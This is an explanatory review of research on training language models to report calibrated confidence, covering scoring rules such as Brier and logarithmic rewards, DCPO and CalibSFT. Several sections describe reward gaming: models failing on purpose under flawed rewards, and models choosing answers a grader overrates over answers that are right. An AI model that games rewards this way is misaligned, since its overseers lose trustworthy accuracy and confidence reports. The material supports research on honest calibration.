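Post-training combines several kinds of training, so comparisons of base and post-trained models, such as the one that showed GPT-4's loss of calibration, don't show which kind was responsible. In one such comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B whether given answers were true. Without the chat format, the base model's ECE was 0.02 and the post-trained model's was 0.58.

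In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data. They trained one copy by likelihood, which means raising the probability of example answers under the logarithmic score. They trained another with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and a third with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for free text, the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct.

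Likelihood training cut the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. This fits the theory, because likelihood training optimises a proper score and the other two don't. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks and included the yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar material. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that likelihood training can repair the damage reinforcement learning does to calibration.

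The choice of example answers used in training affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the reference solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself, its accuracy rose to 94.6%.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Right-or-wrong rewards also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.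 A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading it still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

The same is true of benchmarks that count only right answers, so Kalai and colleagues want the main ones to change their scoring. They think adding a few special tests for false statements would not be enough.

The remedy is a penalty for errors. In the version that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, take from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen threshold. The expected reward for answering is

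p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

If a correct answer scores 1 point, the average score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being correct, is above the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. With p = 0.6, the average score is 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5 but −0.6 at a threshold of 0.75.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried a related approach, directly rewarding models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

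### A reward for honest confidence

Whether a model answers or abstains at a given threshold shows only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead has the model state a confidence c. It then scores the model as if it had answered at every threshold below c and abstained at every threshold above c, and averages the rewards across thresholds.

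To keep the penalty finite, multiply the rewards by 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Adding these up over all thresholds from 0 to c gives c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubled, these are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², or in one formula

R = z − (c − z)²

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reached the same reward by subtracting a Brier score from the right-or-wrong reward. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

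p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The answer's expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.6, a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.36, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Since p² grows with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report that probability as the confidence.

The plain Brier score gives a perfect mark to a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The term z removes this incentive, because such an answer now scores 0, while an honest attempt with a probability p = 0.6 of being correct scores 0.36 on average. The logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier score in this formula. At p = 0.6, its expected penalty for an honest report is 0.67, so the expected total is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

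### The same reward with a grader's verdicts

Using a grader's verdict for z replaces p with q, the probability that the grader approves the answer, as it does with the plain Brier score. An answer's expected reward is then highest at c = q, where it equals q², so the model also learns to choose the answer the grader is most likely to approve.

Suppose a model can give either of two answers, and the grader passes right answers 95% of the time. Answer X is right with probability 0.6, and the grader would pass it 30% of the time if it were wrong, so X passes with probability 0.69. Answer Y is right with probability 0.5, but it is so well written that the grader would pass it 70% of the time if it were wrong, so Y passes with probability 0.825.

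| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Best expected reward with an answer key | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Probability of approval | 0.69 | 0.825 |
| Best expected reward with the grader | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The model gives X with a confidence of 0.6 when it is trained on the answer key. When it is trained on the grader's judgments instead, it gives Y with a confidence of 0.825, but Y is right half the time. The model will still look perfectly calibrated if the same grader tests it.

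An answer key with a crude rule for judging correctness has a milder form of the same problem. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several paragraphs. If such a rule rejected one in ten right answers because of their wording, a model that was 90% sure of the fact would score best by reporting 81%. A test that used the same rule would not reveal the gap between the two figures.

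### Results with the Brier reward

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs that held the answers. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
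|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and ECE added up to 1 in both halves of the table and AUROC was 0.50, so the model assigned full confidence to almost every answer. The Brier reward nearly eliminated ECE on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

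The training prompts also included an instruction to reason about uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward affected calibration more. Without that reasoning, the model trained with the Brier reward still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the reasoning to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Calibration transferred poorly to the other datasets, where the ECE was 0.21, though this was still about half the base model's. When the model gave several contradictory answers to the same question, its confidences in them summed to about 1 on HotpotQA and to more than 1 on the other datasets. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

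### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the reward can reopen the loophole. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different reward formulas and measured its accuracy on questions they had sorted by difficulty.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 32% | 39% | 63% | 21% |
| z − (c − z)² | 31% | 38% | 63% | 20% |
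| z − 2(c − z)² | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| z minus the logarithmic score | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier term changes the best expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model then gets more reward by failing on purpose. With the logarithmic score, this happens when p is below about 0.65. As expected from these thresholds, HotpotQA accuracy fell further with the logarithmic score than with the doubled Brier term. For both rewards, the relative loss of accuracy was largest on hard questions.

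It is unclear why the doubled reward barely affected accuracy on BigMath, even though the model got only a third of the hard questions right. Tan and colleagues do not establish when models discover the loophole. Some of the deliberate failures were replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These count as wrong in the grading, but a user may prefer them to a guess.

Two rewards can both be maximized by reporting the same confidence and still lead to different habits, because they penalize errors in that report differently. With the reward z − (c − z)², where c is the reported confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a report that is 0.2 too high lowers the expected reward as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that treat the two errors differently. One gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the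 probability of being right is 0.6, reporting 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while reporting 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. Across three small models and four sets of questions, rewards that were lenient towards overconfidence generally produced more of it. On medium DeepMath questions, the reward with ln(1 − c) brought accuracy down to 23%, even though answering wrongly on purpose never increases that reward.

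### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that even the Brier reward creates a conflict between calibration and accuracy. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, an update that lowers its confidence can also make the right answers less likely. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, the Brier reward lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where unit tests supplied the labels, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

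Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a confidence reward only to those that state the confidence, so the confidence reward can't directly encourage a worse answer. On the five mathematics sets, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward. On the programming problems, its accuracy was 31.4%.

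The AIME figures make the loss of accuracy from the Brier reward look clearer than it is. AIME has only 30 questions, so the drop is about two questions. Across all five sets, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward averaged 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, less than one point above the model trained with the Brier reward.

DCPO also departs from the theory by rewarding closeness to a target as measured by absolute distance, which isn't a proper score. The target is a weighted average of the share of sampled answers that were right and the correctness of the answer being scored. With equal weights and 60% of the samples right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by reporting 0.8 rather than 0.6. The mixture still worked better in practice than either part alone. ECE was 0.209 when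 the target was only the share of samples that were right, and 0.138 when it was only the answer's own correctness.

### The effect of starting habits

A model can learn only from the confidence levels it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before training and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. They prove that the strength of the push towards or away from a given confidence is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model states 30% confidence once in a thousand answers, training can hardly make it do so more often, however high the reward would be.

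After training with the Brier reward, the model's confidence still fell less than its accuracy when the problems were harder. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. The researchers then train on equal numbers of answers for every target value, so the model learns to state low confidences too. They train it to imitate the reasoning only from right answers.

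The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets on other subjects. All the reinforcement learning used mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Brier reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
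| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 |

CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. The Brier reward didn't reduce accuracy here, so the drop that Ma and colleagues measured may depend on details of the training. On other subjects, DCPO without CalibSFT was no better calibrated than the Brier reward, and no method brought ECE below 0.17.

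Damani and colleagues had earlier tried a warm-up in which they fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 examples with an analysis of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18 but lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT avoided such a loss of accuracy in the school mathematics experiment by Xie and colleagues, possibly because it uses the model's own reasoning.

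Other methods change how the model expresses its confidence or what the confidence is about. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, with a Brier score computed over all the numbers the model might state. *RL-ARC* (2026) covers the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written number with a value that training can adjust directly, without having to sample it first.

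### Verdicts and outcomes under the same reward

The experiments with Brier rewards and their successors took their labels from answer keys or unit tests, so their results don't show what happens when a grader supplies them. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may affect a model's confidence, but they didn't measure this.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the reward z − (c − z)², where c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 if its answer is marked correct and 0 if not. The answer key would supply z for one copy, and a judge who can't see the key would supply it for the other. Both copies would then be scored against the key. Under this reward, the second copy should learn to state the rate at which the judge passes its answers. No such study has been found. Dai and colleagues compared training on outcomes alone with training on outcomes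 plus crowd forecasts, but they were training a separate calibrator for event forecasts.

The closest experiment measured accuracy instead of calibration. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Qwen3 8B learned to write short programs with rewards from a model that judged whether each program was correct, while unit tests measured its real progress. The paper compared two judges. The 4-billion-parameter judge recognised most correct programs, but a larger share of the programs it passed were wrong than with the 30-billion-parameter judge. The paper concludes that recognising correct programs isn't enough to make a judge's rewards useful. Because each judge was used in only one training run, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the runs came from passing wrong programs.

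The question matters most for proofs, advice and other open-ended answers, which have no automatic checker. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that for such answers a judge should give a calibrated probability as the reward, and that the judge must stay calibrated as the model being trained changes. Staying calibrated is difficult because training favours answers that the judge overrates.
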